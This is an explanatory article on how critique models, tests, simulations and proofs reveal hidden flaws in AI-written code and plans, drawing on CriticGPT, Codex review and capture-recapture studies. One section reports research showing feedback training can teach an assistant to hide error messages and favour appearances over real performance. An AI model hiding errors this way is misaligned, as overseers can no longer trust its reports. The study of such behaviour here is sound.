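# Using critique models, tests, simulations and proofs to reveal hidden properties of AI proposals

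## What a person choosing among AI proposals cannot see

People use AI systems to draft programs, plans, legal answers and designs, and then decide whether to use the drafts. A checking tool is a method that shows them more about a draft before they decide. The main ones are critique models (AI models that read a draft and describe its flaws), automated tests, simulations of what would happen if someone acted on the draft, and proofs that a small program verifies step by step. Engineers used tests, simulations and, more rarely, proofs long before AI systems wrote code, but critique models are newer.

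A *proposal* is anything an AI offers for acceptance, such as a program, a plan, an answer or a design. The *selector* is the person who chooses among proposals. A *hidden attribute* is a property of a proposal that matters to the selector but that the selector cannot perceive unaided at the time of choice. Whether an attribute is hidden depends on the selector, since a specialist with a free week might perceive what a busy manager cannot. It also depends on timing, since many attributes come to light only after the program has crashed or the plan has failed, too late to inform the choice.

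Economists sort goods in a similar way. Dulleck's *The Economics of Credence Goods* traces the scheme to Phillip Nelson in 1970 and to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying, and learns about a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni added credence goods, such as many repairs and medical treatments, whose quality the buyer may not know even afterwards. A single AI-written program can have attributes of all three kinds. Its user can see the layout right away and learns whether the program runs by trying it, but may not know for years whether a stranger could break into it.

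### A function that should open only some files

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 programmers, most of them students, a set of security-related tasks. One task asked for a function in the programming language Python that receives the path of a file and opens the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later put the same task to ChatGPT, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, print its answer. Cut down to its working lines, with the last step filled in, the answer amounts to this:

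```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

The `abspath` step turns the request into a full path from the top of the file system and removes detours such as "..", which means "go up one directory". The `startswith` step compares text. A request for "/etc/passwd" fails the comparison, so the function refuses it. A request for "/safedir/../etc/passwd" fails too, because `abspath` has already shortened it to "/etc/passwd".

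But suppose the machine also has a directory "/safedir_private" with a file of keys in it. The path "/safedir_private/keys" begins with the eight characters "/safedir", so the comparison succeeds and the function opens the file. The comparison doesn't check whether the directory's name ends after those characters. Symbolic links (files that point to other files) create a second hole, because a link inside "/safedir" can lead anywhere and `abspath` does not follow links.

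A quick reader has good reasons to approve this code. It reads almost like English: if the path does not start with the safe directory, refuse. In ordinary speech, "starts with /safedir" and "is inside /safedir" mean the same thing, and they give the same answer for nearly every path that comes to mind. ChatGPT's version also has a comment describing the check as one that the file is within the safe directory, so the reader sees the intended meaning before the code, which doesn't implement it. The function also handles "..", the best-known trick against such checks, so a reader who knows to look for that trick will find it covered and relax. To notice the flaw, the reader has to think of a directory that the task never mentions.

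In a study by Perry and colleagues, people accepted cruder code. Participants used Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, whose answers often checked how the path started but typically skipped the cleaning-up step, so even ".." could get through. One participant got a working function for opening a file, added the instruction about "/safedir", and used the resulting version, which had the starts-with check. Of the 33 people with the assistant, 12% wrote a secure solution to this task, compared with 29% of the 14 people without it. Those percentages represent about four people in each group, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for experience and security training, so it is weak evidence that the assistant did harm. The trust ratings are more relevant here, though the numbers are just as small. Assistant users with insecure solutions rated their trust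 in the AI to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions.

The same mistake also occurs in working software. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for the code-scanning program CodeQL, describes it in Java and gives it a security severity of 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records it in a reference file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that AI assistants use to reach files and other tools.

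### Why choosing acts only on what the selector perceives

GitHub's remedy is to end the directory's name with a slash before comparing. If one proposal compares the path with "/safedir" and another compares it with "/safedir/", only the second keeps the neighbouring directory closed. The proposals differ by one character, and a person who does not know why the slash matters has no reason to prefer the safer one. Their choice may then depend on which version the AI tends to write or happens to list first. Asking for ten versions instead of two does not help if all ten look alike to them.

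Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, offer a mathematical model of such a comparison. Write *s* for what is really the case and *o* for what the person observes. Several different *s* may lie behind the same *o*. The person holds a belief *B(s | o)* about which of them is true, and each *s* has a true worth *G(s)*. The person therefore values an observation at

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

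and prefers *o* to *o′* with probability

P = σ( β [ V(o) − V(o′) ] ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β measures how reliably the person picks what looks better to them. If the two proposals produce the same observation, the two values cancel and P = σ(0) = ½. The true worths have dropped out. One proposal could be harmless and the other ruinous, and the choice between them would still be a coin toss.

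Lang and colleagues built this model to study training by human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Repeating the choice during training makes the problem worse. In their simplest example, an assistant installs software and can discard error messages. A person who sees no error cannot tell whether the installation failed and the assistant hid the message, or the assistant never tried to install anything. If the person interprets the lack of a message optimistically, the assistant learns to hide errors. The paper also proves that, when each situation always produces the same observation, a system that is optimised on such feedback but falls short of the best behaviour must seem to perform better than it does, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both.

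The theorem does not apply directly to a person who chooses only once, because that choice trains nothing. But the models that write today's proposals have often been through this kind of training, so one might expect a disproportionate share of their remaining flaws to be ones that earlier judges could not see.

The model makes an exception for a person who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. Such a person could give correct feedback without observing anything. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, but in a weaker version of the same idea, a source's good record is a reason to accept its work unread. A record can help a person choose between sources, but not between two proposals from the same source.

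The pattern also appears outside programming, in legal advice. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI systems. They conclude that the advice's practical effect depends on how credible readers find it, not on how accurate it is. A minority of users compare answers from several models, and some ask a forum about the advice before acting. Others rely only on its lawyer-like form and emotional reassurance, which a layperson can recognize without being able to tell whether a court would agree.

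### Four reasons why an attribute is hidden

Some attributes are visible in the proposal itself, but the proposal is too long or too specialised for the person reading it. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python to review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers took a median of about fifty minutes per example and still caught far fewer of the bugs than AI models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge (of a particular software library, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Scientists face the same limit. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert said of a serious problem found by an AI that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find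 this out". Another thought an AI's criticism was correct but could not be certain, having not gone through all the code. The tool that suits such attributes is a critique model, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was trained to find bugs in code. It reads the whole proposal and returns *findings*, which are specific claims that something is wrong, so the selector can go straight to the lines in question.

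Other attributes show only when the proposal runs. The text of a program determines what it will do, but a reader may not be able to work that out, especially where the program calls libraries whose code is elsewhere. For example, someone who sees `abspath` in the file function and doesn't remember how it treats ".." can't find out by rereading the word, but running the function on a path that contains ".." quickly shows them. In a test like this, someone runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what should have happened.

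Whether the file function does any damage depends on things outside it, such as whether a neighbouring directory has a name that begins the same way, what that directory holds, and who can send paths to the function. An administrator could later create "/safedir_backup" and expose its contents without anyone changing the code. Such properties depend on the surroundings and on later events, and they matter even more in plans than in programs, because a plan for routing ambulances or rationing water consists almost entirely of interactions with its surroundings. Simulation is well suited to revealing these properties because it runs the proposal in a model of the surroundings, though it can reveal only what the model contains.

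Sometimes the selector wants to know whether a claim holds for every possible input, such as "This function never opens a file outside /safedir." A test that finds one bad path refutes the claim, but there are far too many paths to confirm it by testing. A proof can establish the claim for all paths at once, based on the text of the program and a list of stated assumptions. The selector doesn't need to follow the proof, because a proof checker, a small program, mechanically verifies each step.

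The reasons a property is hidden match only roughly with the tools that reveal it. A security specialist can see the gap in the file function by reading the code, a test can expose it if it uses the right path, and the gap would prevent any valid proof that the function is safe. It can be hidden for several reasons at once, and which matters most depends on who is choosing and what they already know.

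### Two kinds of error, and two things a tool needs

A *false acceptance* is a bad proposal that the tool lets through, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad proposals it lets through. A *false alarm* is a good proposal that the tool rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good proposals it rejects. An experiment in *Broken by Default* (2026) measured only the first rate. It used AI-written programs that Z3, an automated logic solver, had proved vulnerable. The researchers asked the models to review the security of 89 programs they had written. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, a false acceptance rate of 21.3%. CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs on which the researchers ran it, a false acceptance rate of 100%. Because every program was vulnerable, the experiment could not measure false alarms, and a tool that rejected all code would have had a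 false acceptance rate of 0%. Any calculation of what a tool adds for the selector therefore needs both rates.

False acceptances also make it harder to measure how common flaws are. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, analysed 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. Most of those files are probably sound, but the 87.9% also includes any flawed files that the analysis missed.

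A *specification* is a precise statement of what a proposal must do, which the proposal is checked against in a test or proof. The instruction about "/safedir" is only a partial specification, because it doesn't settle whether a link stored inside the directory but pointing out of it counts as inside. Perry and colleagues had to settle such questions to grade their participants. Their written criteria list ".." and links as ways out of the directory. They do not list neighbouring directories with similar names, although a "secure" grade required that there be no security mistakes.

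A *test oracle* is the means of judging whether the behaviour seen in a test is correct. If somebody runs the file function on "/safedir_private/keys", it returns an open file and no error message, which looks like success to a person who expects the function to open files. The test exposes the flaw only if the oracle already specifies that the function should refuse that path. Somebody has to write that requirement down, which is the basis for the objection that checking tools only move the selector's problem elsewhere.

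## Measuring how much a tool adds to what the person sees

To measure a checking tool, a tester first names a single attribute that is narrow enough to grade, such as "the function opens no file outside /safedir, whatever path it receives." "The code is secure" is too vague, because two competent graders could disagree about the same program. The tester then collects proposals that are known to have or lack the attribute and that resemble the ones the selector will face. They run the tool on all of them and count the false acceptances among the bad proposals and the false alarms among the good ones.

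Finding out the true state often takes the most work. Strict tests can sort good programs from bad, but they sometimes require a detail that nobody asked for, so someone has to check the labels too. Rechecking only the cases where the tool and the label disagree biases the result towards the tool, because labels can then change only in its favour. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) therefore rechecked all 90 of their labels in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* and changed 11.

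The two error rates describe the tool by itself, but the selector may already see some of what the tool finds. Suppose the tool catches 53 of 100 bad proposals, a false acceptance rate of 47%, and the selector, reading alone, also catches 53. How much the tool adds depends on how many of the same proposals they both catch. If they catch the same 53, the tool adds nothing, and 47 bad proposals get through. If the tool is equally likely to catch a proposal whether or not the selector caught it, it finds about 25 of the 47 that the selector missed. If the tool catches all 47 that the selector missed, no bad proposal gets through.

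For this reason the last step compares the selector with and without the tool, preferably by randomly assigning people or proposals to the two conditions. Showing the tool's output to someone who has already judged a proposal is less reliable, because people can find flaws just by looking again. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reread the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of those cases they found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% got a similarly poor rating. Some of the 24% is therefore probably due to the second look, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

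*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's overlap with human knowledge matters when accuracy is the same. The researchers asked 421 people to guess house prices from six facts about each house, then to revise their guesses after seeing an AI model's estimate. They disguised two of the facts as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so participants could make little use of them. One model used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four undisguised facts. On their own, the models had almost the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%.

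Guo and colleagues also estimated how much each model could add. They predicted the true price from people's unaided guesses alone, then from those guesses together with the model's estimate, and compared the errors. By this measure, the six-fact model could add more than twice as much as the four-fact model. In practice, it reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the four-fact model. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A tool can contain information that the selector lacks without the selector using much of it.

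### The share of accepted proposals that are good

A selector who relies on a tool's verdict wants to know how many of the accepted proposals are good. The answer depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of bad proposals among those that arrive. Write *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Good proposals make up 1 − b of the total, and the tool accepts a share 1 − f of them. Bad proposals make up b, and it accepts a share a of them. So

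good share among accepted = (1 − b)(1 − f) / [ (1 − b)(1 − f) + b·a ]

One of the AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested on code had a false acceptance rate of .47 and a false alarm rate of .06. Suppose it receives 600 proposals, of which 100 (16.7%) are bad.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Bad | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Total | 517 | 83 | 600 |

Overall, 83.3% of the proposals are good. Of the 517 that the tool accepts, 470 (90.9%) are good. A selector who uses only accepted proposals still gets a bad one about once in eleven times, compared with once in six without the tool. Discarding the rejected proposals unread would also lose 30 good ones, more than a third of that pile.

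The same calculation is easier to do in odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by (1 − f)/a, here .94/.47, or about 2. Odds of 5 to 1 become about 10 to 1. If half the proposals are bad, the odds rise from even to about 2 to 1, and the good share rises from 50% to about 67%. So with the same tool, a selector may be fairly comfortable accepting proposals from one source and quite uncomfortable accepting them from another. If a equals 1 − f, the multiplier is 1 and the verdict carries no information, as with a tool that rejects 40% of everything at random.

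These figures are approximate. The false acceptance rate comes from 26 errors on 55 bad proposals, and its standard 95% interval runs from about .35 to .60. With the base rate at 16.7%, the good share falls from about 93% to 89% over that range. The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which could be false if a source with more bad proposals also produces subtler ones. If the selector discards some proposals before running the tool, both the base rate and the error rates should come from the proposals that remain.

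### Choosing one proposal out of ten

Often the selector has several acceptable proposals and wants the best one. A simple model shows how much a partial view of a hidden attribute helps. Suppose there are ten proposals, each with a visible attribute V, such as how clearly a plan is written, and a hidden attribute H, such as how well it would work. V and H are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The selector values them equally, so a proposal is worth V + H.

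The largest of ten independent draws from this distribution averages 1.54. A selector who sees only V and picks the highest therefore gains an average of 1.54 on the visible attribute and zero on the hidden one. If the selector could see both, they would pick the highest V + H. That sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the average gain would be 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Hiding H therefore reduces the average gain by 0.64 standard deviations of a single attribute.

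Now add a tool that gives each proposal a score T, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose correlation with H is ρ. The best guess at H from the score is ρT, so the selector should pick the highest V + ρT. Then

expected gain = 1.54 × √(1 + ρ²)

With ρ = .5 the gain is 1.72, so the tool closes 28.5% of the gap between 1.54 and 2.18. The last column of the table shows the expected gain for a selector who treats the score T as if it were H and picks the highest V + T. That gain is 1.54 × (1 + ρ)/√2.

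| Correlation ρ of the tool's score with the hidden attribute | Gain if the selector weighs the score correctly | Share of the gap closed | Gain if the selector takes the score at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0% | 1.09 |
| .2 | 1.57 | 5% | 1.31 |
| .5 | 1.72 | 28.5% | 1.63 |
| .7 | 1.88 | 53% | 1.85 |
| .9 | 2.07 | 83% | 2.07 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 100% | 2.18 |

Weak tools add little in this model, because when the correlation ρ is small, the benefit grows roughly with its square. Below a correlation of about .41, a selector who treats the score as accurate chooses a worse proposal, on average, than one who has no tool, because noise in the score outweighs what they could see for themselves.

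The model depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that V and H are independent, since a system trained to please people who see only V may produce proposals that improve V at the expense of H. If the correlation between the two attributes is −.5, choosing on V alone gains only 0.77, while seeing both attributes gains 1.54. The ten proposals may also be very similar, which would leave less to gain from choosing well. The bell curve suits attributes that vary by degree, such as speed or cost, but the accept-or-reject calculation is a more natural fit for a rare and ruinous flaw. Finally, the tool's score must be independent of V, because a score that only reflects how well a plan is written adds nothing to what the person already sees.

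### What the information is worth

Decision theorists put a price on this kind of improvement. The *value of information* is the expected result of the best decision with the information, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, apply the idea to a person who already knows something. If H now stands for everything the person knows and A for the AI's output, the marginal value of the output is

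v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

which is the value of having both minus the value of what the person had already. It is zero if the output only repeats what the person knew, however accurate the AI is.

The tool's net value is this value minus the cost of running it, the delay, and the time the selector spends reading its output. In the model of ten proposals, if one standard deviation is worth $1,000, the tool with a correlation of .5 adds about $180 to the choice. The selector has to run it on all ten proposals, so it is worth using only if running it and reading the result cost less than $18 per proposal.

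For accept-or-reject decisions, a tool's value depends on how much the selector gains from a good proposal and loses from a bad one. If each good proposal among the 600 in the earlier example is worth $100 to the selector and each bad one costs them $300, accepting everything yields $20,000. Accepting only the 517 that the tool lets through yields $47,000 − $14,100 = $32,900. The tool is therefore worth $12,900, or $21.50 per proposal, before subtracting its cost.

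If a bad proposal costs less than about $57, the selector should accept even the proposals the tool rejects, because the 30 good ones are worth more than the 53 bad ones cost. If a bad proposal costs more than $1,000, even the proposals the tool accepts lose money overall, so the selector should reject everything. In both cases the tool has no value, because its verdict doesn't change what the selector does. This assumes the selector can only accept or reject. A selector who can also inspect proposals more closely might still use the tool to decide which ones to inspect.

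A tool can also be worth more to a selector than it would be alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each recognise 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient, and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%, which can change the treatment.

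All these values hold only if the person uses the information perfectly. For squared error and similar measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that the person's actual benefit equals the marginal value minus a penalty for misuse, and it can be negative. They concentrate on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both the person and the AI have relied on the same evidence. For example, someone reading the file function might be reassured by the comment that the check keeps files inside the safe directory, and a critique model might approve the function because of the same comment. Its approval would then add little, but the reader could easily count it as a second opinion.

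Guo and colleagues analysed an existing dataset in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. An AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%. Scoring the AI alone would have greatly overstated how much it helped them.

### Estimating what everyone missed

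All these calculations need a false acceptance rate, which is difficult to measure if nobody knows where the faults are. One solution is to plant faults, as contractors did for McAleese and colleagues. The contractors also wrote a description of each bug so that other people could check whether a critique mentioned it. Planting faults also helps because many natural samples contain no serious fault, and graders may overlook the faults that do exist. But planted faults can only be used to measure what a tool misses, and measuring its false alarms still requires proposals known to be good.

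Planting faults can also show how many natural ones remain. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace the method to a researcher named Mills. Suppose a tester plants 50 faults, and a tool finds 40 of them along with 24 natural ones. If the tool finds natural faults at the same 80% rate, there were 30 of them and it missed 6. If natural faults are harder to find and the tool catches only 40% of them, there were 60 and it missed 36.

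Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa that planted faults are much easier to find, which would make a tool look better than it is. The contractors' bugs were probably harder to find than natural ones, which would make a tool look worse than it is. The researchers asked the contractors to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, and the resulting bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than a comparison set of natural bugs. But that set was also biased, because it contained only bugs that a person had already caught. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs differ considerably from the errors that AI models make naturally.

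*Capture-recapture* needs no planted faults. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, applied the same reasoning to misprints. Two reviewers read a text independently. Suppose it contains M faults, the first reviewer finds each with probability p, and the second finds each with probability q. On average the first finds Mp faults, the second finds Mq, and both find Mpq of the same ones. If the actual counts are A, B and C, then

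M ≈ A·B / C

and the number that neither reviewer found is about (A − C)(B − C)/C.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and a second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20. If the second reviewer also found half of all faults, those 15 imply a total of about 30. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about 5 remain unseen. Chance alone can make the estimate wrong, especially when the counts are small. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, developed a combinatorial model to work out how well the estimate performs.

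The estimate is too low if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the text also contains 20 faults that neither reviewer is able to recognise. They still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and still conclude that 5 remain, when the true number is 25. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, write the calculation in a form that makes the dependence explicit. Here it becomes

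unseen faults = α × (A − C)(B − C) / C

where α, the odds ratio, is 1 if the reviewers' finds are independent and greater than 1 if they tend to find the same faults. With the 20 unrecognisable faults, α is 5. The reviewers cannot calculate it from their own lists, because doing so requires the number of unseen faults.

Even partial blind spots can make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 easy faults, which each reviewer finds with probability .8, and 40 hard ones, which each finds with probability .1. Each reviewer finds 20 faults on average, and about 13 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 30, half the true number of 60, even though neither reviewer influenced the other. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer looks only for security flaws and the other only for slow code, because they will find few of the same faults.

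In practice, underestimates seem to be the usual problem. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected, and for which the researchers had lists of known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be large. They recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others, with at least four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues later reviewed the research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations favoured a model of the kind Briand and colleagues recommended,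 but that the field still needed experience of applying it. Running one critique model twice is a poor substitute for a second reviewer, since both runs are likely to miss the same things.

An easier method is to ask reviewers what share of the faults they think they found. El Emam and colleagues asked 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom to do this after inspecting code, and the median relative error of the resulting estimates was zero. High and low guesses balanced out across the group, but any one engineer's guess could still be far off.

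Even with an exact count of the remaining faults, the selector would not know how likely someone is to encounter one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) treats that likelihood as a separate question and notes that estimating it from a count usually requires a description of how people will use the software, which is hard to obtain. For instance, the file function's flaw with similar directory names counts as one fault on every machine, whether or not anyone there could exploit it.

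## Using a critique model to find flaws

A critique usually contains several findings, each about a passage quoted from the proposal. McAleese and colleagues print what CriticGPT wrote about the file function. It quoted the line with the starts-with check and called the check insecure because users could get around it with symbolic links or similarly named directories. It recommended Python's `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method.

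A selector who had never thought of a neighbouring directory now has a claim to test, and the test takes a minute:

```python
"/safedir_private/keys".startswith("/safedir")              # True
os.path.commonpath(["/safedir_private/keys", "/safedir"])   # "/"
```

The first line confirms the flaw. The second shows that the recommended function would catch it, because the two paths have only "/" in common and a check that requires "/safedir" would refuse the request. But `commonpath` doesn't follow links either, so a link at "/safedir/link" that points to "/etc/passwd" still appears to be inside the safe directory. The check also needs `os.path.realpath`, which does follow links. CriticGPT was right about both flaws, but the one function it named fixes only the first, so a selector should check a suggested repair separately from the reported flaw.

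McAleese and colleagues chose this critique as an illustration. It shows what a useful finding looks like, but not how often critique models produce one.

### The first critics reviewed summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write summaries and to criticise them. Each task gave the model a passage and asked about one aspect of it. In one example, the model had to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king. Its answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, which the reader learns only from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

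The models learned by imitating people. Paid labelers wrote and criticised summaries, judged whether summaries had any flaws and whether critiques were helpful, and rewrote summaries in response to critiques. The researchers trained one model on all these tasks together, so it could use the same knowledge to write summaries and to criticise them.

They then asked labelers to find as many flaws in a summary as possible. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed and the most promising first, and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries were written by the model, people trying to write good summaries, and people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

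With the model's help, labelers wrote about 50% more criticisms. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They took about as long as the unassisted labelers, apart from the time needed to write the extra criticisms.

Assistance increased the number of valid criticisms without much changing the share that were wrong. Labelers edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted, so they could have been accepting bad ones. The deliberately flawed summaries helped to rule this out, because their writers knew the flaw and could check whether a labeler had found it. Assisted labelers found it 45% of the time and unassisted labelers 27%, each with a standard error of about five points. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted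 ones.

Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and many concerned something the summary had left out. The task was also fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept. They point out that a labeler may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one, and that this problem gets worse on harder tasks.

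### What a model can detect but not put into words

A model might give a flawed answer a low score and still fail to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this. The model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers compare three ways of choosing one:

- *Generate*: take either answer at random. Its average quality is the baseline.
- *Detect*: have the model estimate the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and take the answer with the lower estimate.
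- *Explain*: have the model write a critique of each answer, have a person judge how valid and serious each critique is, and take the answer with the less serious critique.

If "detect" picks better answers than "explain", the model has information about quality that is missing from its critiques. The researchers found this gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, but found the reverse for six-digit addition and multiple-choice questions about a text. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. The gap between detecting and explaining did not shrink as models grew.

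Part of the gap may come from cues other than flaws that anyone could point out. For example, a model that estimates quality might recognise the style of a labeler who often writes poor summaries, and rate the summary lower for that reason. The comparison also measures quality by people's judgments, and the labelers overlooked many flaws. Still, the result is a reason for a selector to ask a critique model for the probability of a flaw as well as a critique. The selector can't verify a high probability if the model doesn't identify a specific flaw, but it may justify a closer look.

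### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

CriticGPT applied the same idea to code. The contractors who planted and described the bugs also ranked several critiques of each altered piece of code. They recorded whether each critique named the planted bug, and whether it invented a problem or complained about something trivial. The researchers trained a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts these rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

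Planting a bug made it easier for the contractor to judge critiques, because someone who has just broken a program knows at least one bug a critique should mention. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code without planted bugs, the critics did much worse in automated evaluations. They suspect that people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

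Training did not settle how much a critique should contain. A critique with more findings is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers therefore added a search when the critic is in use. It generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

score = reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

where m sets how much to favour longer critiques. Suppose one candidate criticises two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another criticises five and has a reward score of 0.7. With m = 0 the short one wins. With m = 0.2 the scores are 1.4 and 1.7, so the long one wins. The two tie at m = 0.1. The researchers usually used a setting that produced four criticised passages on average, but said they did not know which balance was best.

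When code contained planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The evidence is less clear for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The paper's abstract gives 63% as the rate at which contractors preferred model critiques to human ones, but OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

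The evidence extends beyond programming. CriticGPT had learned from code, but in one experiment its critiques led people to downgrade answers rated "flawless", most of which were not code.

McAleese and colleagues also tested people and CriticGPT together. Contractors started with the model's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add others. They often kept or deleted comments, but added fewer of their own. The teams wrote much more complete critiques than people alone. On planted bugs, their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's, but they invented fewer problems. At a given level of completeness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than the model did at any setting of the search. OpenAI reported that a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

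People removed only some of the problems that the critique model invented, and OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. The tests also used short answers whose bugs a critic could point to in one place. The study did not cover flaws that arise from how several files interact, which are harder to quote and explain.

### A reviewer that reads the whole codebase

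*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later put into daily use. It is part of Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, and reviews *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a team must accept before they become part of its code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and it automatically reviewed every one within the company.

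Earlier code reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding text. That is fast, but many flaws depend on code elsewhere. A reviewer that sees only the file function has to guess whether another part of the program lets users create links inside "/safedir" or already rejects every path that contains a slash. OpenAI's reviewer can search all the project's files and run code to test a suspicion. When the researchers gave these abilities to GPT-5, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

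The researchers gave up some *recall* (the share of existing flaws that the tool finds) to improve *precision* (the share of its findings that are correct), because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a checking model used only in training needs to favor recall instead, because no one has to read its false alarms. A team can also change the balance through written instructions, which can range from "report only the most certain and critical issues" to "share everything."

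Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures are a rough guide to precision, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment when a deadline is close. They don't measure recall, because flaws that the reviewer missed produce no comments. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer later bug fixes in accepted pull requests, which is more relevant to a selector, but they give no number.

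They also tested how much computation a review needs, using serious issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code, the reviewer still found a large share of these issues. Its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank. This is a reason for caution when selecting AI proposals, especially where one underlying model both writes and reviews, as in Codex. The test contained only issues that the earlier reviewer had found, so it could not reveal issues that both reviewers miss.

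### When a finding is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether to show a finding to a person. With p as the probability that the finding is correct, its expected value is

p × (cost saved) − (cost of verifying) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

The reader has to check each finding, whether it is a real flaw or a false alarm. A false alarm can also do further harm, such as prompting a needless change to working code or making the reader take the next finding less seriously.

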